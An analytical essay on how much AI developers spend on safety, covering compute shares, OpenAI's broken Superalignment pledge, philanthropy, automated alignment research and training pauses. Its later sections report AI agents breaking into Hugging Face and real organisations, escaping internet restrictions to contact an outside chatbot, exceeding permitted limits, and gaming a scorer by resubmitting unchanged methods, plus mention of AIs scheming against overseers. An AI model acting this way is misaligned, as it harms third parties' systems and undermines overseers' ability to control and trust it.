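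Reuters and Infobae both report that safety accounted for 12% of the compute used in research carried out by AI agents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead describes the 12% as AI-driven work's share of all research compute. The Reuters reading looks more likely, since Infobae independently describes the figure the same way. If it's right, agents used a larger share of their compute for safety than the company as a whole did.

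The 6% is a share of research compute only. If the July week was typical and the same share applies to the $5.9 billion that Tom's Hardware estimated for training, research and internal use, safety work used about $356 million of compute in the first half of 2026. That is about 4% of Anthropic's total compute bill and 2% of its revenue. Both assumptions could be well off, so these figures are only rough estimates.

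These percentages are not a reliable measure of effort. Anthropic itself cautions, as IT之家 reported, that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. A team of 50 people who read transcripts and design tests might use almost none. The figures also cover only one week, and Anthropic sorted the work itself, so outsiders have to take the figures on trust for now. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor measurements like these.

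Only rough counts of safety staff are available. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, looked at the companies' staffing and suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* roughly estimates that 2,000 to 3,500 people work full-time on AI safety worldwide, at a cost of $550 million to $1.3 billion. This estimate is unaudited and covers a broader group, including people at universities and independent organisations and PhD students. Even $1.3 billion is only about 7% of what Anthropic alone spent on compute in the first nine months of 2026.

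Another approach is to count publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected the titles of the companies' research output and used a language model to judge whether each was about safety. The method takes few resources and anyone can repeat it, but it measures only what companies choose to publish. A developer may keep its best capability research secret and publicise its safety research, which would inflate the safety share. Some of the titles came from company blogs and others from an index of papers, so the companies aren't strictly comparable. The author considers the measurement accurate but doubts how closely it relates to what people want to know.

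No frontier developer has published an audited dollar figure for its safety spending. Anthropic's accounts group costs into serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing, so safety researchers' salaries are included in the same total as other researchers' salaries. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking two better measures, the share of a company's research spending that goes to capital such as compute and how its researchers divide their time, partly to find out whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

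Even a complete safety budget would leave out some of the largest costs. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses Dario Amodei's list of choices the company made at its own expense, including very strict filtering of biology requests, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these were costly, though he thinks circumstances left Anthropic little choice in several cases. The cost of each was mostly revenue that Anthropic never earned. A month's delay to a major model could cost more than a year of interpretability research.

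Charitable giving can skew estimates of safety spending in the other direction. Anthropic recorded about $2 billion in the third quarter for matching donations, according to Sacra. That is several times the estimate above for six months of safety compute. How much of it counts as safety spending depends on how the recipients use it.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

If safety's share is small and hard to measure, one remedy is to promise a fixed share in advance. OpenAI tried this in July 2023, when it set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

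Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never kept the promise. They said leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that its total allocation never came close to 20%. Its two heads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned that May, and Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported in August that more researchers had left over the summer, including OpenAI's co-founder John Schulman.

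In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that the team got only about 1% to 2% of compute, and on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of the article. Twenty percent of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024 would have been about $1 billion, twice the cost of its final training runs, while 1% to 2% would have been $50 million to $100 million. These accounts rely largely on unnamed sources, some of whom may have left on bad terms. But two publications reported a large shortfall nearly two years apart, and the refused requests are consistent with those reports.

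The pledge was also vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. Quartz reported that, according to one of Fortune's sources, OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20% each year for four years or 5% a year for four years. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute on the day of the pledge, the first reading would commit 80 units in total and the second would commit 20.

The pledge was also tied to the compute OpenAI had at a fixed date, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company grew. If the company's compute tripled every year, as OpenAI's roughly did between 2025 and 2026, it would have 2,700 units by the fourth year. A safety team with 5 units a year would then have about 0.2% of the total, and one with 20 units would have under 1%. On the most lenient reading, 5% of the original amount would be 1.7% of a total that had since tripled, which is within the range the New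 Yorker reported. The announced figure therefore guaranteed the team little compute, though this doesn't explain why OpenAI would refuse the team's requests.

### Earmarked budgets as a remedy

Any fixed share seems hard to justify under the equal-marginal-return rule. If the best split depends on what the next dollar achieves, a promise of 20% will usually be wrong and stay wrong as circumstances change. A share that is too high funds work that achieves little, while one that is too low can become a ceiling because managers can cite it whenever the safety team asks for more.

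That objection would be stronger if developers applied the rule well. A manager with a launch in three weeks can measure what a block of chips would do for the launch but not what it would do for safety. The safety team can lose out in many small decisions like this without anyone deciding to cut its budget. An earmark is crude, but it takes those decisions away from the manager and may do better than case-by-case judgements that consistently go against safety.

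OpenAI's experience suggests that for an earmark to work, the pledge would need to state the total that the share applies to, and that total would need to grow with the company. The pledge should also specify the quantity and quality of the chips, and how soon the safety team gets them after asking. Someone outside the management chain needs to see the usage records and have the power to act on them. Safety work has to be defined strictly, or the firm can meet its target by relabelling other work. Under the broad definition, the hypothetical firm with a $1 billion budget could meet a 20% pledge without changing anything it does.

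More ambitious schemes limit capability work instead of guaranteeing a share for safety. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's September report mentioned both reserving compute for safety and limiting the share available to AI research agents. Dean and Larsen set out a detailed scheme for limiting capability work in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Each company would log every job it runs, with the chip-hours, user, model and data involved. It would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and publish the totals. In their example, capability research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

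A cap like that is more practical than a 20% pledge because the company doesn't have to find useful safety work for all the compute it takes away from capabilities. It can sell the rest to customers. A cap also needs less precise measurement. Dean and Larsen argue that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, auditors could easily confirm a cut from 66% to 20%, but they would struggle to confirm a small guaranteed share for safety, because the possible error would be larger than everything Anthropic now seems to spend on safety compute.

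## How much money safety work can absorb

Reserving money for safety helps only if someone can put it to good use. A field's absorptive capacity is how much it can spend in a given period before an extra dollar achieves too little to be worth spending. Two people who agree about what every available project would achieve can still disagree about capacity if they differ on how much a dollar must achieve to be worth spending.

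A rough estimate that circulated among donors in spring 2026 shows how much this matters. Its author put spending by AI safety non-profits at about $1 billion a year, and guessed that doubling it would roughly halve what the marginal dollar achieves. If every further doubling had the same effect, the marginal return would be

V′(x) = k / x

where x is annual spending in billions of dollars and k is what the marginal dollar achieves today. A donor who stops when a dollar does half as much good as it does now could spend $2 billion a year. One who would accept an eighth could spend $8 billion, and one who would accept a fiftieth could spend $50 billion. Each doubling adds the same total benefit, so the step from $4 billion to $8 billion achieves no more than the step from $1 billion to $2 billion. The author guessed only at the first doubling, and returns could fall faster after that.

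### What holds research back

Safety research done by people is cheap by this industry's standards. EA Crux Project's estimates of the field's size and cost imply that each full-time worker costs roughly $275,000 to $370,000 a year. Doubling the workforce would add at most about $1.3 billion a year, if enough suitable people existed.

For now, the amount of money safety work can absorb is limited mostly by the number of people who can train new researchers. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that Anthropic has many more promising research directions than people to pursue them. Newcomers need time and supervision before they can help much. Suppose the field has 500 people able to train others, each can take on two trainees, and training takes two years. The field would gain 500 researchers a year, and paying all 1,000 trainees $370,000 each would cost $370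 million. A bigger budget wouldn't produce more researchers until some of the trainees could supervise others.

Good research questions are less scarce inside a developer than outside it. But it also takes experienced people to turn a broad worry, such as whether a model might hide its intentions, into an experiment that a newcomer can finish.

Donors also need staff who can tell good proposals from bad ones. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, had three people assessing technical safety grants in late 2025, and they gave out about $140 million that year. At that rate, giving away $10 billion a year would take more than 200 assessors, and the whole field had perhaps 30 to 60. This shortage looks easier to fix than the shortage of researchers. Coefficient Giving's team had tripled over the year, its grants had grown about as fast, and the team thought its grants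 were still doing about as much good per dollar.

Checking results is harder to speed up. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic has more money and better access to its own models than any outside group, so the failure suggests researchers didn't know what to test for.

Outside researchers also face limits on access. UA.News' *OpenAI залучить шістьох дослідників Apollo для оцінювання безпеки ШІ*, relaying TechCrunch, describes a pilot in which six evaluators from the research organisation Apollo will work inside OpenAI. They will see relevant code, data and training records, and can query unfinished versions of models. But the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI can limit the evidence Apollo publishes to support its findings. A donor could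 pay for more evaluators, but OpenAI would still decide how many to let in.

### A list of ways to spend billions

In November 2025, a pseudonymous author posted a list of ways to turn very large sums into lower AI risk. The author thought much better opportunities were available at the time, and offered the list as a floor for when donors had used those up. Its main figures were:

| Use | Cost | How the author got there |
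|---|---|---|
| Salaries to draw staff from AI companies into safety | up to $7bn a year | 50 people at $100m each, 200 at $10m each |
| Public awareness | up to $500m a year | A guess, well above the roughly $80m a year of a US anti-smoking campaign |
| Computing for safety research | about $100m a year | A very rough guess |
| Protective masks for everyone in the US | about $3bn, once | 3 masks each at $3, for 350 million people |
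| US residence permits for foreign researchers | $100m, once | 100 people at $1m each |

That comes to nearly $11 billion in the first year, about two-thirds of it for salaries. The author called the salary figure the most extremely optimistic case. At an average of $28 million each for 250 people, most of the $7 billion goes to higher pay rather than more work. Many of the best researchers are already rich and loyal to their employers, and some may have little interest in safety or talent for it. Meta made offers of around $100 million in its hiring drive and, in the author's view, didn't attract much top talent.

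Such offers could also push up pay for people already in the field. If 3,000 of them each got a raise of $1 million, safety spending would rise by $3 billion a year without any new research. But each researcher who moved from capability work would leave a developer with a position to fill, which some donors would count as a benefit.

The $100 million computing figure looks too low for the field as a whole. Anthropic's safety work may have used about $356 million of compute in the first half of 2026, according to the rough estimate in the previous section. The $100 million figure makes more sense for researchers outside the companies, who mostly told the author they weren't short of compute. The author suspected that they hadn't imagined what they could do with a lot more.

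The mask estimate is simple arithmetic, and factories already make masks. Masks would reduce the harm if someone used AI to design a dangerous pathogen, though they wouldn't help with a deceptive model or a cyberattack. Three masks may not last one person through a long epidemic, and stored masks eventually need replacing. If they lasted five years, the programme would cost about $630 million a year.

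Three entries on the list had no firm figure. Donors could pay for the computing that AI agents need to do safety research, once agents are good enough at it. Developers could pay AI models for reporting misbehaviour by themselves or other models, which the author thought could absorb almost unlimited money. Any scheme that can raise its payments could do the same, so this is little evidence of capacity in the sense used here. Donors could also pay developers to take precautions that are slightly too expensive for them otherwise, such as better physical security at data centres. This needs few new researchers, but developers have an incentive to request money for precautions they would have taken anyway.

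### Philanthropic money

Much of the demand for such lists comes from people who expect Anthropic's listing to produce enormous donations. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, separates the money into three streams:

- Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns.
- Employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, according to a TechCrunch estimate at $95 a share, and the company's matching gifts would add about $53 billion.
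- The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their personal stakes, worth about $112 billion at the offering price.

The first two streams were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share but $144 billion four days later, because the share price had fallen. The prospectus describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable. The Public Benefit Fund has no announced timetable for giving. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* points out that the fund is a company, not a foundation, so it doesn't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year. If it followed the 5% rule that applies to most private foundations in the United States, it would give away about $3.7 billion a year, several times what AI safety non-profits now spend.

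Most of this money may go to causes other than AI safety. Anthropic's gifts so far include $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs and $150 million for a fellowship that places young workers in non-profits. Its staff are also strongly interested in global health and animal welfare. Before the listing, the spring estimate put the money available for AI safety at almost $100 billion, while someone its author respected guessed $40 billion.

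Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Non-profits have reason to be careful about hiring before these donations arrive. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its charitable fund disappeared, and some people who had left jobs to start safety organisations had to compete for much less money.

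The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has a similar gap between wealth and spending. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 0.025% of what it held at the end of the year. Its giving has since sped up, and TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports that it approved $1 billion of grants and paid out several hundred million dollars over eight months in 2026.

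The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience". According to the foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI*, resilience covers cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, AI's effects on young people and protection against engineered pandemics. OpenAI says the model safety money will support independent testing, industry standards and basic research, but the foundation hasn't published how much of the $25 billion that will be. A foundation job advertisement describes the resilience team as small, so it may run into the same shortage of grant assessors as other funders.

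A widely discussed 2026 essay argued that safety research can't absorb billions because the field has only a few thousand people, but media and politics can because film studios, advertisers and campaign staff already exist. It proposed spending billions on films, advertising and organising to make voters care about AI, and billions more on lobbying and elections. In a spring 2026 poll, voters had ranked AI near the bottom of 30 issues. The essay also argued that developers will ignore technical advances unless the law requires their use.

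Political work can clearly absorb more money than it gets, but the essay's figures suggest hundreds of millions of dollars a year rather than many billions. The essay put the AI industry's federal lobbying in 2025 at $105 million, the funds of an industry political group at $125 million, and Meta's spending on state races at $65 million. Matching all three would cost $295 million. A film with the budget of *Barbie* would cost up to $300 million more, and a campaign as large as Barack Obama's in 2012 would cost $1.1 billion. Together these come to about $1.7 billion, and much of it would be needed only once or every few years. Beyond some point, voters may also resent the advertising, and the November 2025 list limits spending on public awareness to $500 million a year for this reason.

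Political work on AI safety is also short of people. Leicht writes in *The flood* that few established advocacy groups had credible political operatives in charge when Anthropic looked for a group to support. Some of the biggest pools of money also can't be used for this work. Anthropic has ruled out using its Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, and US law limits lobbying by charities and bars them from election campaigns. Anthropic has given $40 million from other company funds to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

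How much money political work can absorb is a separate question from how much good the money would do. *The current bottleneck is political will not research* cites tentative guesses from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world carries on roughly as it is, and about 7% with a strong international agreement and a slowdown. These figures don't include the chance that a campaign would bring about such an agreement. But if they're anywhere near right, a few hundred million dollars that made an agreement slightly more likely could do more good than billions spent on research.

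### Buying AI labour

The most plausible way to spend very large sums on research is to have AI agents do it, because a customer can buy more agent time without hiring anyone. In November 2025, the list's author wrote that AI couldn't yet automate safety research. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported an early result on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tried the approach on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery of users and obeying disguised harmful requests.

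For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method and write it up. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests. The agents could see one another's scores and build on the best methods. The rules banned copying good behaviour from a stronger model and disqualified methods that significantly damaged the trained model's general abilities.

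The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap. The researchers combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results and is zero if a method makes no progress on even one test. Closing 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another gives √(0.9 × 0.1) = 30%, where an ordinary average would give 50%.

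The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas for seven of the failures from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety, who had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans submitted an idea once and never saw how it scored, while the agents could keep improving theirs. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and because the scores are noisy, the highest is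 likely to be partly luck.

The agents' lead looks much smaller against the best human proposal than against the average one. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the six human ideas closed 20% on average. But Anthropic says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. Researchers might have fixed some of those problems if they could have run the experiment even once.

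The prices probably matter more for absorptive capacity. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chip it trained models on, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. At $4 an hour, $1 billion would buy 250 million hours, or about 28,500 agents working round the clock for a year. Anthropic already had a similar number of agents doing research and engineering of all kinds in August.

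People would still have to check at least some of the work. If every 100 agent-hours needed one hour of human review, that $1 billion would create work for 1,250 full-time reviewers, more than a third of the field's current workforce even by the higher estimate. At one hour per 1,000, 125 reviewers would be enough. The number of agents a safety team can use therefore depends heavily on how much it can trust automatic checks.

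In this study, the checks worked fairly well. A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the methods the researchers reported came from a cheating attempt. But the researchers chose failures that already had good tests. They cite an argument by Aleksandr Bowkis and others that automated research can be dangerous where people judge the results badly, because errors then go unnoticed. *Can we safely automate alignment research* also treats evaluation as a central problem, and adds that the AIs doing the research might be scheming against the people they work for.

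In a smaller experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. Chen and colleagues warn that they measured only the ten failures they set out to fix, and didn't test whether the improvement would survive further training. The result makes it reasonable to expect that agents could soon make good use of large sums on well-defined problems. It gives much less support for spending billions on problems like the one Anthropic's audits missed.

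### Delay as a use of capital

A developer can also spend money on safety by pausing a training run or holding back a model while researchers study it, because it keeps paying for staff and compute in the meantime. Delay can absorb billions without any new hires, and it gives existing researchers more time before the next model arrives.

Anthropic's $69.8 billion of commitments due in a year come to about $5.8 billion a month. A training pause would idle only part of the capacity this pays for. If training, research and internal use kept their estimated 66% share of Anthropic's compute, stopping all of them would affect about $3.8 billion of capacity a month. Stopping only final training runs would affect about $380 million a month if those runs used a tenth of research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024.

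These are upper limits on the waste, because Anthropic could move many of the chips to safety experiments or to customers, who want more compute than it has. A pause in late 2026 would also cost less than these averages suggest, because not all the contracted capacity has arrived yet. Anthropic spent about $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

Lost growth could cost more than idle chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October. If a pause delayed that growth by a month, monthly revenue would be about $830 million lower than without the pause, which adds up to $10 billion over a year. That assumes all the growth depends on new models, which is surely too pessimistic, since customers can also find more uses for existing ones.

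If a developer with 200 safety researchers pauses for three months, the researchers gain 50 extra researcher-years before the next model. If the pause covers only final training runs, the affected capacity costs about $1.1 billion, or $23 million per researcher-year, which is close to the average salary on the November 2025 list. If it covers all training, research and internal use, the cost is about $11.5 billion, or $230 million per researcher-year. The narrow pause looks like much better value unless the wider one prevents a serious accident or the safety team can use the chips.

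Several developers paused work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The paused training was meant to prepare its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's 2026 compute budget of about $50 billion averages $1.9 billion every two weeks, but the pause involved only part of that capacity, and OpenAI may have used that part for other work.

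Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of its models and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had earlier disclosed that Claude models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without going outside the permitted targets. A new test like this requires researchers' time more than money, and is most useful before the next round of training.

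OpenAI stopped work again in September after an agent in a training run got round internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI halted the run and said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and much of their tool use, until it was confident of better safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

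Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permitted limits. OpenAI had already paid to train it, so the main cost of shelving it was lost sales.

In all these cases, developers stopped after something went wrong, and they might have done so for commercial reasons alone. A model that breaks into other companies' systems exposes its developer to lawsuits and frightens customers. Under the narrow definition of safety spending, only the part of each delay beyond what was commercially justified would count, and outsiders can't tell how long that part was. The cases show that a developer can stop expensive work at short notice, even one that loses as much money as OpenAI.

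### How real the shortage is

Safety research done by people does face a shortage of researchers. Doubling the world's safety workforce would cost around half a percent of the $249 billion that Anthropic had after its listing, but even Anthropic could not find and train the extra people within a year. More money for training and grant assessors would help, but it would take years to have its full effect.

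Other uses for safety money seem scarce largely because people count only research projects. Excluding salaries, the November 2025 list would still cost nearly $4 billion in its first year, mostly for masks. A three-month stop to all of Anthropic's training, research and internal use would add up to $11.5 billion. Together, these come to about $15 billion, which is 6% of Anthropic's $249 billion and roughly 20 times what its safety teams may be spending on compute in a year. AI labour could add billions more if automatic checks improve. Philanthropists have fewer options, because they can pay for masks and agents but can't pause a company's training run.

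Some of these uses may be poor value. The masks would help with only one kind of catastrophe, and a pause is worth little if researchers already have what they need or don't know what to look for. A longer pause could absorb almost any sum, since a full year would affect about $46 billion of capacity on the same assumptions. But the first month after a serious incident, when researchers are finding and fixing a known fault, is probably worth much more than the twelfth, though nobody has measured how quickly the value falls.

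## The argument that leftover money goes to capability

The safety uses counted so far would take about $15 billion of Anthropic's $249 billion in a year, which leaves some $234 billion. There is a simple argument that money like this will end up making models more capable:

1. The firm has surplus capital.
2. It has already funded all the safety work worth funding.
3. It won't hold the remaining money or return it to investors.
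4. Capability work can take almost any sum and still earn the firm a good return.

So the surplus goes to capability.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because the firm could also buy other companies or rent more chips to serve its customers. For it to follow, premise 4 has to mean that capability work would earn more than those uses. Premise 2 also contains a comparison, because whether a safety project is "worth funding" depends on what else the firm could do with the money.

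### A worked example

Suppose a firm judges all its spending by what it is worth to the firm, in dollars. Once it has spent s billion dollars on safety in a year, the next safety dollar is worth 9/(1 + s). The first dollar is worth 9, but after $2 billion the next one is worth only 3. A dollar of capability spending is always worth 1.5. The firm does best if it funds safety until the next dollar is worth the same in both uses:

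9 / (1 + s) = 1.5, so s = 5

Suppose a firm has a budget of $10 billion and splits it equally between safety and capability. If the budget grows to $100 billion, safety still gets $5 billion and capability gets the other $95 billion. Safety's share falls from 50% to 5%, although the firm cares about safety as much as before and hasn't cancelled any projects.

A sixth billion spent on safety would still be worth about $1.4 billion to this firm. The firm spends that money on capability instead only because doing so would return $1.5 billion. Premise 2 can therefore be true by the firm's own estimates while plenty of useful safety work goes unfunded.

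The table shows how the $100 billion budget divides when one assumption changes at a time:

| Change | Value of the next safety dollar | Safety | Capability | Held as cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9/(1 + s) | $5bn | $95bn | $0 |
| Safety work has twice the capacity | 18/(2 + s) | $10bn | $90bn | $0 |
| The firm values safety twice as much | 18/(1 + s) | $11bn | $89bn | $0 |
| A dollar of held cash is worth 1.6 | 9/(1 + s) | $4.6bn | $0 | $95.4bn |

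If the capacity doubles, the first safety dollar is still worth 9, but the value of each additional dollar falls half as fast, as if the firm had found a second copy of every project. If the firm instead values safety twice as much, it has the same projects, and each is worth twice as much to it.

An outsider who sees $5 billion in the accounts can't tell whether the firm lacks safety projects or places a low value on them. A better test is to ask the safety team what it would do with another billion dollars. If it has no good answer, the firm is short of projects or people. If it has a list of projects that management turned down, the firm places a low value on the work. OpenAI's refusal of chip requests from its Superalignment team suggests that it placed a low value on the work, while Anthropic has more research directions than people to pursue them, which suggests that it is short of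 people.

Neither doubling changes the allocation much. Safety would get half of the $100 billion only if the firm had ten times the capacity or valued safety 8.5 times as much. But if the value of held cash rises from 1.4 to 1.6, the firm moves the entire $95 billion out of capability.

The switch is that abrupt only because the example keeps capability's return at 1.5 however much the firm spends. Suppose instead that the return starts at 1.5 and halves after $50 billion, following 75/(50 + c), where c is capability spending in billions. A firm that had to spend all $100 billion would put about $15 billion into safety and $85 billion into capability, and its last dollar in either use would be worth 56 cents. If it could keep money, and valued each dollar kept at a dollar, it would spend $8 billion on safety and $25 billion on capability, and keep the other $67 billion.

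The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3 and on how quickly the return on capability spending falls as that spending rises. The first two premises matter less than they seem to.

### The first two premises

Premise 1 holds for Anthropic over one year but not over ten. It fails for OpenAI, which needs new funding to keep operating, and for Alphabet, whose approved plans already use more cash than its operations generate.

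That is a weak objection, though, because a firm can use up its surplus on the capability spending that the argument predicts. Before Alphabet approved its plans, it could still decide what to do with tens of billions of dollars.

Premise 2 is false if it means that no useful safety work remains, because developers could still pay for longer pauses, stronger security and more automated research. The premise may well be true if it means only that the next safety dollar is worth less to the firm than the next capability dollar. But the public's gain from that safety dollar differs from the firm's, and a firm that ignores the difference will stop spending on safety too early.

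### Jensen's free cash flow theory

Premise 3 is a prediction about managers, and economists have debated similar predictions for decades. The best-known reason to believe it comes from Jensen (1986), who argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* that managers with spare cash tend to spend it on growth, even when shareholders would do better to receive it.

Jensen defined "free cash flow" more narrowly than accountants do, as the cash left after a firm has funded every project with a positive net present value. A project's net present value is its future returns, discounted for delay and risk, minus its cost. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a project that costs $100 million and pays $121 million in two years has a net present value of zero, because $121 million divided by 1.1 twice is $100 million. If it pays $150 million, its net present value is about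 $24 million.

Managers have several reasons to spend leftover money anyway. A bigger firm gives them more power, and their pay tends to rise with sales. Firms often reward middle managers with promotions, which are easier to hand out when the organisation is growing. Managers who fund projects with the firm's own cash also don't have to justify them to outside investors.

Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, which left oil companies with a lot of cash just as falling consumption meant the industry needed to shrink. By 1984, the ten largest had cash flows of $48.5 billion. The companies kept exploring for oil even though, by the estimates Jensen cited, each dollar spent found reserves worth anywhere from less than 60 cents to 90 cents. They also bought businesses they knew little about, as when Exxon bought a maker of office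 equipment and Mobil bought a retailer.

Jensen's argument about spending on oil wells does not automatically apply to spending on data centres, because he made an exception for fast-growing firms with large, very profitable projects. These firms have no free cash flow in his sense, and they have to keep going back to investors, who can judge their plans each time. His main remedy, debt that forces managers to pay cash out, matters less for them.

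Premises 3 and 4 are therefore in tension. If capability work earns a good return on almost any sum, a frontier developer has no free cash flow as Jensen defined it, and its shareholders should want it to spend the money. If capability work earns a poor return, Jensen's theory applies, and managers may spend the money on it anyway. The surplus can go to capability in either case, but shareholders would push the firm to spend more in the first case and could restrain it in the second by demanding their money back.

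Jensen's theory also doesn't predict what managers want to build. Most of his evidence came from managers who wanted larger companies, and managers who care a lot about safety might spend the money differently.

### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative to Jensen's theory is that firms with money invest it because they have good projects. Managers know more about those projects than investors do, and investors who can't tell good projects from bad ones may offer too little money or ask for too large a share of the company. A firm in this position leaves profitable projects undone until it has cash of its own. To outsiders, its spending would then look much like the waste Jensen described until the returns came in.

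Other economists treat cash as insurance, which counts against premise 3. Di Nola (2018), in *Idiosyncratic Firm Risk, Cash Holdings and Lumpy Investment*, found that uncertainty raises cash holdings more in industries where investment comes in occasional large amounts. A firm that buys one machine a month can skip a month when sales are poor, but a firm that needs a whole factory can't buy a tenth of it, so it saves in advance. *Capital Supply Uncertainty, Cash Holdings* models firms that don't know whether outside money will be available when they want it.

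AI developers have both problems, because they rent capacity in huge blocks and can't count on investors. On this view, a dollar in the bank could easily be worth more than a dollar to them, as in the last row of the table.

Jensen himself cited a study of 12 large companies by Gordon Donaldson, who concluded that managers tried to maximise the purchasing power they controlled, including cash and credit. Such managers would hate to return money to shareholders, but they would have little reason to spend it all quickly, because a large balance already gives them much of what they want.

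### Firms that won lawsuits

*What do firms do with cash windfalls?* (Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1994) studies how managers use surplus cash by looking at American companies that won lawsuits. These wins were close to giving some firms a large sum at random, without improving their business prospects.

They started with 110 companies that newspaper indexes listed as winning or losing legal awards between 1980 and 1986. They dropped all cases where the award might have changed the firm's opportunities, for example by holding back a competitor, which left 34. They then kept only awards at least about as large as the firm's recent annual operating income. After they removed firms that had lost and firms with missing documents, 11 winners remained. Most of the disputes concerned discontinued products or events long past. The median award, after tax and legal fees, equalled 22%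 of the firm's assets.

These firms had poor prospects, as measured by Tobin's Q, a firm's market value divided by the book value of its assets. A Q below 1 suggests that investors expect the firm to turn a dollar of investment into less than a dollar of value. The firms' median Q was 0.52, so managers who served their shareholders should have paid most of the money out.

| | If managers serve shareholders | If managers want to keep the firm alive and under their control | What happened |
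|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in existing business | No change | No change or a small rise | Median rise of 6% of the award |
| Expansion into new lines of business | Little or none | Rise | Five of the 11 firms bought their way into new lines |
| Dividends | Rise, unless the firm buys back shares | No change | Median change of zero |
| Long-term debt | No change or a fall | Could go either way | Median rise of 15% of the award |
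| Pay of top three executives | No change | Rise | Median rise of 16% of the award |

The median firm spent about as much on acquisitions as it had won. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a credit collection business. Many of the firms sold their new businesses within a few years. The firms also bought back some shares, mostly from large outside shareholders who might have challenged the managers.

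Blanchard and colleagues also compared each firm's value after three years with what it would have been worth if it had put its investment money into an account earning 10%. On their simplest measure, the median firm was $31 million worse off. On another, the median loss was close to zero, so the evidence that firms spent the money is stronger than the evidence about how much they wasted.

Three firms that made no significant acquisitions merged with other companies within three years. The researchers suggest that holding cash made them attractive targets. If that's right, managers who want to keep their jobs have a reason to spend money badly. The threat of a takeover is much weaker for a company as large as Anthropic, which few buyers could afford.

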